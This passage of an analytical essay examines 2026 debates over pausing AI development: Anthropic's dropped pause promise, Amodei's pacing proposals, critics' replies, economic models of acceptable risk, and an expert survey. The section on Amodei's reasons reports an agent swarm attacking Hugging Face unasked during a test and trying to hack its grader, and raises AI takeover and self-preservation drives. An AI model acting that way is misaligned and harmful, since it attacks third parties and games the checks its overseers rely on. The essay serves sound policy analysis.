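He also doubted that a lone pause would alarm governments into acting. He thought that, in the politics of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He compared the situation to a contest in which the leader can offer a draw more credibly than someone who is losing. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and had written them down, but he kept the document private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether those circumstances had arisen.

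### A promise that others relied on

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked the company for announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, and didn't think it should pause merely because it had said it would. But many people worried about AI had treated the RSP as a compromise, accepting that Anthropic would keep building in exchange for its promise to stop at a certain point.

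Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast. The best written evidence is an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. In 2026 Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic could never change them. That is consistent with what he wrote, but a condition the company can delete when it becomes inconvenient is a poor answer to someone who wants to know when it would pause.

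Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic had benefited from seeming more committed than it was. He said the company and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said that the first version and many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that companies try out safety policies voluntarily so that bad ideas can be discovered before they become law. Karnofsky was less apologetic. He said he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change almost beyond recognition, and had seen few specific examples of people making important plans around a promise.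 One commenter replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to remove the if-then structure that was the reason for having an RSP.

Habryka didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise either. He called the old RSP unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. He said Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for having made it. This seems correct. Dropping a bad promise may be the best choice, but it makes the next promise less believable, and a joint slowdown would require developers to believe one another.

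Williams and Freund had no part in writing or defending the policy, and their first reaction was negative. They became more favourable after comparing Anthropic's three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but invoke the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the third. Invoking the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they didn't think much had been lost.

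They still worried that other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". They also pointed out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own logic required it to campaign much harder for regulation than it was.

### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

In 2023 Siméon Campos predicted that an exception for reckless competitors would cancel a developer's commitments just when people needed them. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause because of competition, although it rewrote its policy before it reached a threshold where it had to choose whether to pause. Yudkowsky, who had called the policy empty from the start, asked people to notice that he had been right.

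The policy still had some effect. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made these so hard to evade without something like an RSP, since the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. So Anthropic kept its commitments except when doing so might have made it fall behind its competitors.

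Hubinger and Christiano had expected RSPs to make regulation easier, and in part they did. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have them. Karnofsky conceded that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. One reader objected that under the EU's Code of Practice, developers agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. That is closer to the original idea than Karnofsky acknowledged, but it still relies heavily on the developer's own judgement. Hubinger now says people should put less weight on his 2023 argument, because it depended on regulation that has become extremely unlikely.

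The prediction that campaigning for a pause would produce only partial measures is harder to score. Karnofsky thought the weak political will of the past three years was even worse news for the pause movement than for RSPs, because he had seen almost no appetite for limiting training runs. Habryka answered that political support was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly better. He had wanted an early pause mainly because it would make later ones more likely. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money went to evaluations and conditional commitments instead, though others thought this was too high. Nobody can say what the same talent and money would have achieved in a campaign for a pause.

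Partial measures did arrive later in 2026. Campaigners may have helped, but the developers themselves gave other reasons for them.

### From an option to a request

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its own research it was handing over to AI. The company warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted by Scientific American. Fortune (2026) went further than this wording, describing the post as urging an industry-wide pause just as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

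In July, the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories worked for competing AI companies and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helps explain why so many people could sign. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

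Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
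- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves.

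The next proposals came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. The law would also let the government block the training or release of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities.

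Anthropic took some smaller steps by itself. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It had also postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, though smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improves its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

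On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if nobody could understand it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also complained that OpenAI had paused in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

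OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. A shared limit needs a number that outsiders can check, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI calculates its figures on private code. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Amodei wants them set in law.

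Neither had happened by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) does describe two proposals: a Californian plan for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and a revised federal bill that treats recursive self-improvement as a new kind of catastrophic risk.

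### Did the danger change, or the politics?

In February, Anthropic explained the revision mostly in terms of feasibility, saying that governments weren't acting, rivals wouldn't stop, and some safeguards were out of reach. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was not prompted by a belief that existing systems now posed a high risk of catastrophe.

Both reasons Amodei gave in September were about the threat model. First, he said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm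 could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers.

He also changed his mind about what developers could do with extra time. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He called current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" and thought that even one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023, supporters of a conditional pause had made the same argument for waiting to pause, though the alignment researchers Scott Alexander had spoken to disagreed.

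By September, senior people at rival companies had also signed a letter asking for ways to slow down, so Anthropic no longer had to assume that its rivals would ignore a pause. That doesn't fully explain Amodei's support for a slowdown, because he thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless even if everyone had agreed to it. The new threat model seems to explain why he wanted a slowdown, and his view of what was feasible explains why Anthropic did so little to slow down alone. In November he still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed that people could build it safely.

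### Opponents of a slowdown

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made the clearest objection from the US administration's side. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies being regulated. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. Someone could share all of Amodei's fears and still accept this argument. Limiting the rules to frontier models would address much of his objection, but safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

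Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project disputes both the danger and the proposed remedy. In response to Anthropic's June post, it pointed out that humans were still around three years after the 2023 open letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. It has also published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful, autonomous system. The point about human survival is weak, because three safe years with weaker models are little evidence about models that can do most AI research.

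IGP's argument about politics is stronger. A worldwide pause would require the United States, China, Russia and others to trust one another and open their hardware to foreign inspectors. Each would have a reason to cheat, and nobody could force a large country to comply. An effective pause would also require worldwide surveillance of computing. IGP thinks Anthropic's warnings encourage the US government to treat AI as a weapon, as it once treated encryption, and considers this militarisation the real risk. These are good reasons to doubt that a global halt would work, but they are weaker objections to a 60-day waiting period under US law, which needs no other country's consent.

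Developers won't need extra time if Yann LeCun is right that AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

Another objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check what it has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining start. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The blogger takes this as evidence that some delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also that Anthropic presented old news as leadership. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if they were free to publish what they saw.

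### Critics who want much more

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that pacing is a step in the right direction but far too weak. The group used its forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians with very wide uncertainty, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

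| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The same model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

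These estimates are a problem for Amodei even on his own assumptions. He hoped for an extra year or two, and a 60–90 day waiting period would provide only a few months of that. The rest would have to come from the government's power to block unsafe models. Like the original RSP, this power depends on someone deciding that a model has passed a capability threshold and that its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic had reported in February that the science of evaluation often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because he expects endless disputes over whether a particular model is safe.

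Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would be impossible without China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei wants international agreements too, but he relies more on export controls to preserve the American lead. If Lifland came to believe that one or two years of work on current models would be enough, he would lose most of his case for an immediate pause.

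Some people inside the companies hold views closer to Lifland's than to Amodei's. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. He thinks the copied precautions don't make up for the harm of racing, because even Anthropic's own are "woefully inadequate".

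In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether the six-week delay comes close depends on how one measures it. The delay gives up about half of Anthropic's lead of perhaps three months over its nearest American rival, but on Lifland's estimate it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days.

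## Telling disagreements about scenarios from disagreements about values, temperament and interest

When Anthropic's leaders asked for a slowdown in 2026, they said the danger had grown. David Sacks said they wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. Both explanations fit the proposal, so we can't tell from the proposal alone whether it came from a forecast, a value, a habit of mind or a financial interest.

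A change in values can look exactly like a change in forecast. In the invented example of Ana and Ben, openness had an expected loss of 2 + 58*p* and secrecy had one of 10 + 30*p*, where *p* is the probability of a hard takeoff, so secrecy was better when *p* was above about 29%. Suppose Cara puts *p* at 40%. She expects a loss of 25.2 with openness and 22 with secrecy, so she recommends secrecy.

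Now suppose Cara comes to care twice as much about concentrated power. The loss from secrecy in the gradual case rises from 10 to 20, so secrecy's expected loss becomes 20(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 20 + 20*p*. The break-even point moves to 18/38, about 47%. At 40%, secrecy's expected loss is now 28 and openness's is still 25.2, so Cara tells the developer to publish. Her forecast hasn't changed, though an observer would probably guess that she had become less worried about a hard takeoff.

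### Four tests and their weaknesses

One test is whether each side would adopt the other's strategy if it accepted the other's scenario. In the argument over openness, Alexander and Sutskever each granted much of the other side's case if its scenario was right, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about the scenario. But such answers are easy to give, and people rarely change one belief at a time. Someone who imagines a gradual takeoff may also start imagining competent governments. Failing the test doesn't prove a difference in values either. Belrose opposed even a pause that worked, because of a separate forecast about the risk of tyranny.

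Another test is whether people changed their positions when the evidence about the scenario changed. Actual changes of mind are better evidence than hypothetical ones, but evidence and interests often change together, which makes it hard to tell which one was responsible. For example, OpenAI's leaders began to expect that AGI might arrive overnight, and in the same period they realised they would need far more money. A person who doesn't change their position may also think the evidence is weak, as Hanson did about AlphaGo Zero.

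The cleanest way to isolate the effect of values is to check whether people with the same forecast but different values recommend different things. But few people publish both their probabilities and how bad they think each outcome would be. Economists and philosophers can make the comparison hypothetically by holding the risk fixed and changing the values.

*Does a financial or social interest predict the position better than the forecast does?* This is nearly impossible to answer for one person. Someone who believes that careful developers reduce the risk may take a job at one, and will then own its shares. What they wrote before taking the job is better evidence than what they wrote afterwards. It is also too easy to find an interest behind any position, because an AI company can profit from going faster and, if Sacks is right, from rules that slow everyone down.

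### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a model to show how much people can disagree about using AI even when they agree about the danger. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year it runs, and asks how long people should leave it on.

Whether to run the AI for another year depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones puts this at about $250,000 for an American, while average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Running the AI for another year puts 1% of that value at risk and raises consumption by 10%, so the gamble is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption (10%/1%).

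As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises from six towards ten. How fast it rises depends on the *curvature* of utility, or how quickly additional consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). The symbol *c* stands for consumption as a multiple of its present level.

- If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches ten only when people consume 55 times as much as they do now. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.
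- If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still accept different gambles, one eight times as dangerous as the other. The forecast also matters. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, neither person should switch the AI on at all, because the ratio should rise only to five and it is already six.

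Jones adds that poorer people should be more willing to take the risk. With γ at 2, the same formula gives a ratio of 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, who should accept an annual risk of up to 4%. The ratio is 6 for the average person, who should accept up to 1.7%, and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average, who should accept up to 0.8%. If all three put the risk at 1%, the richest would want to stop and the other two would want to continue.

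In a second version, all the risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
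| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Halving mortality justifies much more, because people would be risking their lives to gain more life. Someone who would accept a 4.9% risk could move to 29% by becoming more optimistic about medicine, which is a change of forecast, or to 35% by changing their attitude to consumption.

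Caring more about the future can raise or lower the risk from AI that someone will accept. When Jones gives future years much more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. So we can't predict which strategy a longtermist will favour without also knowing whether they expect AI to extend life.

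Jones made up the annual risks to illustrate the model and doesn't claim to know whether the world should stop. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. And he leaves out safety research, which might make waiting worthwhile. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code that had hidden cases where a pause was the best choice. Some disagreements about strategy evidently come from mistakes rather than from values or forecasts.

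### Bostrom on people alive now

Nick Bostrom noted in 2016 that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to want fast progress. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out how much more. He sets aside everyone not yet born and asks when superintelligence should arrive to give living people as much life as possible.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and kept everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* that everyone dies immediately, increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

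Launching now or never isn't the real choice, so Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers reduce the risk. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the rule is to launch once it drops below about 19%. At that point another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom would otherwise have lived to benefit. Starting from a 50% risk, reaching this threshold would take a little over nine years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that the threshold rises to 69%.

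Bostrom then makes the assumptions more realistic by counting later years for less than earlier ones, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with the curvature he takes from health economics, 0.26, would decline that coin flip. But applied directly to 40 and 1,400 years, this curvature lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, because the possible gain is so large.

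In Bostrom's more detailed models, researchers make their fastest safety progress just after they have built a system ready for launch and can study it directly. The best course in these models is often to move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That resembles the conditional pause some people proposed in 2023, although Bostrom reaches it mainly by counting the people who die while they wait. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

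The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his view of AI, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that Bostrom hasn't become less worried about extinction. He objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

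This comes close to a real example of two people with similar forecasts and different values. At a 20% risk, Bostrom's simplest calculation favours launching, while Haggstrom would ask for a vote, as he presumably would at 1%. Better evidence about takeoff wouldn't resolve that disagreement. But Bostrom restricted the paper to the interests of living people and left those of future generations for later work, so the two men may disagree less than the paper and the reply suggest. Haggstrom considers that restriction a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusion. His guess about what most people would accept is an empirical claim that a survey could check.

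The calculation also leaves out moral rules that nearly everyone holds. In a footnote, Bostrom lets readers interpret the risk as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years would break even. Letting a technology go ahead isn't the same as killing people, but adding up life-years doesn't distinguish between them.

### Larry Page and Elon Musk

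Bostrom and Haggstrom both think human extinction would be terrible. Google co-founder Larry Page may have seen the replacement of humans differently, if the stories about his quarrel with Elon Musk are accurate.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, set the quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page at Musk's 44th birthday party, held at a Napa Valley resort in July 2015. Page accused Musk of preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*. Musk agreed that he was pro-human. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party two years earlier. In Isaacson's version, as reported in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk warned that AI might replace humans entirely, and Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed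 them.

Even if Musk and Page had both expected machines to replace people, Musk would have wanted to prevent it and Page might not have, so no forecast could have settled their disagreement. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses the quarrel alongside a report that some "effective accelerationists", who want faster technological progress, don't care whether AI replaces humans. Evidence that a hard takeoff is likely would give such a person no reason to slow down.

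But the quarrel also involved a forecast. Musk told a court in April 2026 that Page had predicted utopia and that he worried Page wasn't taking the risks seriously (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Someone who expects AI to make people safe and happy can dismiss Musk's fears without being indifferent to extinction. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether Page would still have wanted to build AI if he expected it to replace humans. The question he asks in Isaacson's version suggests that he might have, though machines could surpass people without replacing them.

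Both men also had interests at stake. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Musk had urged Demis Hassabis not to sell and told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson, attributes the final break in the friendship to Musk hiring Sutskever away from Google. In court Musk testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" He was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission, so it helped his case to say that the company began with a moral principle. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented the company's success without him. The quarrel clearly illustrates a disagreement about values, but these accounts are a poor basis for judging what Page believed.

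### What surveyed experts believed

Most disagreement among AI experts doesn't seem to be about whether humans matter more than machines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 57% of respondents agreed that some present or future AIs might have welfare that people should care about. This view had little connection with their other answers. (Someone can hold it and still be horrified by human extinction.)

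Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Their answers formed two loose clusters:

- People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks.
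- People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

These are beliefs about how AI will behave, so they belong to the threat model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the two groups in discussing why experts' estimates of doom range from 0% to almost 100%. But many of the correlations are weak, and plenty of people held beliefs from both clusters. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them.

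Field also asked how well respondents knew basic ideas in AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to think the risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). Another idea was *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

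Field's own experiment gives little support for his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. He gave each respondent a short text by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner or a WIRED journalist who didn't mention extinction, then asked the same questions again. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. Reading for under five minutes is a weak test, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's much longer study hardly changed their views either. People who already worry about AI probably also read more about it, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and worry.

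The survey offers a little evidence about financial interest. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. If salaries from AI companies explained scepticism, the gap between industry and universities would probably be larger. Industry respondents were also the least likely to agree that safety work wastes time.

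Safety researchers' answers do differ from those of other respondents. This could be because their careers depend on the risk being real, but people who fear AI are also more likely to choose that career. The sample is too small to distinguish between the two explanations. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that Field calculated them from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

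### Temperament, moral rules and motives

The curvature γ in Jones's model is partly a matter of temperament, since cautious and bold people will choose different values. It can also reflect a considered view about how much risk a society should take to become richer. Both can lead to the same value of γ, so the value alone doesn't show which one is behind it.

People also differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. Field connects his results to AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take the philosophical approach imagine very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that today's systems couldn't carry out.

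Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that years of building AI had made him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking", meaning predictions of AI behaviour from first principles. Haggstrom replied that if Amodei had learned something in the laboratory that made instrumental convergence less dangerous, he should explain it. This is a fair demand, because distrust of theory doesn't show where a particular argument goes wrong, even though it can be a reasonable response to a long record of failed predictions.

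One way to check for temperament is to look at a person's views on other subjects. Someone who distrusts long arguments about economics and nuclear war as well as AI probably has a general habit of mind, while someone who distrusts them only about AI may have a specific objection or a motive. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed possible personality differences between its two groups but didn't test for them.

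Trust in institutions is harder to classify. Yudkowsky's low opinion of governments may reflect his temperament, but it also leads him to predict that they will respond badly to a warning shot, and events can prove that prediction right or wrong. The same is true of Karnofsky's hope that a pause in one country would persuade others. When someone turns a general attitude into a testable prediction, it makes sense to treat that prediction as part of the scenario.

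Someone who follows a moral rule may not change her mind when her estimate of the risk changes. Suppose a researcher believes that nobody should help build a technology that might kill everyone. Anthropic might convince her that her work would lower the overall risk by a percentage point, and she could still refuse the job. The argument that somebody else will build it anyway wouldn't persuade her either. Haggstrom's demand for consent is similar, because he would want a majority to agree even if an expert could show that the gamble was a good one. People who argue from rules can spend a long time debating takeoff speeds with people who add up consequences, even though the answer wouldn't change the first group's position. The 2023 argument about candour was partly like this, since Leahy and Alfour objected to concealment itself as well as to its effects on policy.

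Interests can divide people even when everyone reasons honestly. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. As in Bostrom's calculation, someone who cares only about the living loses less if humanity ends. Binder infers from this that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, because a selfish developer may respond to a lower risk by launching when it would otherwise have waited.

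Interest may also change the forecast itself, through motivated reasoning. Haggstrom suspects Amodei of this, and thinks that glory and ambition influence him more than money. Amodei's call for a slowdown later in 2026 counts against the simplest form of the accusation, since someone determined to rush would be unlikely to ask Congress to slow development. It doesn't refute the accusation, because leading the industry to safety would also bring him glory. The same motive can thus explain opposite actions, which is a reason to distrust arguments from motive in general. They become useful when someone says beforehand what a person would do with the motive and what they would do without it.

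### Verdicts on the earlier disputes

The table applies the four tests to the disputes. "Scenario" includes forecasts about governments and rival developers as well as about AI.

| Dispute | Main source of disagreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Scenario, with different views of what counts as evidence | Medium |
| OpenAI's founders and Alexander, 2015 | Scenario | Medium |
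| OpenAI's retreat from openness, 2017–2019 | Changed scenario and need for money, in unknown proportions | Low |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2018–2021 | Scenario | High |
| Pausing and responsible scaling policies, 2023 | Scenario, mostly about politics | Medium |
| Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, 2023 | Long-run scenario, with different starting assumptions | Medium |
| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Scenario | High |
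| Anthropic and the critics of building at the frontier | Scenario and interest | Low |
| Rival national strategies, 2024–2026 | Scenario, and which outcome is worst | Low |
| Anthropic's dropped promise, February 2026 | Competition, more than a new view of the danger | Medium |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Changed scenario | Medium |

The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is the most likely to be about scenarios, because they feared the same outcome, had no obvious financial stake in the answer, and gave different advice that followed from what each expected. This is less certain for Hanson and Yudkowsky, because Hanson might have been content with a future that Yudkowsky would call a catastrophe.

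People's expectations about governments explain their positions on pausing AI development better than how likely they think catastrophe is. Personal interest also explains some positions poorly. Karnofsky, for example, favoured a global pause even though he is married to Anthropic's president. But a pause that nobody expects is easy to endorse, which is one reason to have only medium confidence in these conclusions.

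Anthropic is the hardest case because its interests have usually aligned with its stated threat model. A company that cared only about winning might have held back Claude in 2022, when it had little to lose, and dropped its promise to pause once competition meant that pausing would put it at a disadvantage. A company that sincerely believed a careful developer has to stay at the frontier might have done the same. The two would act differently if a rival was about to overtake them and they had strong private evidence that their next model was dangerous.
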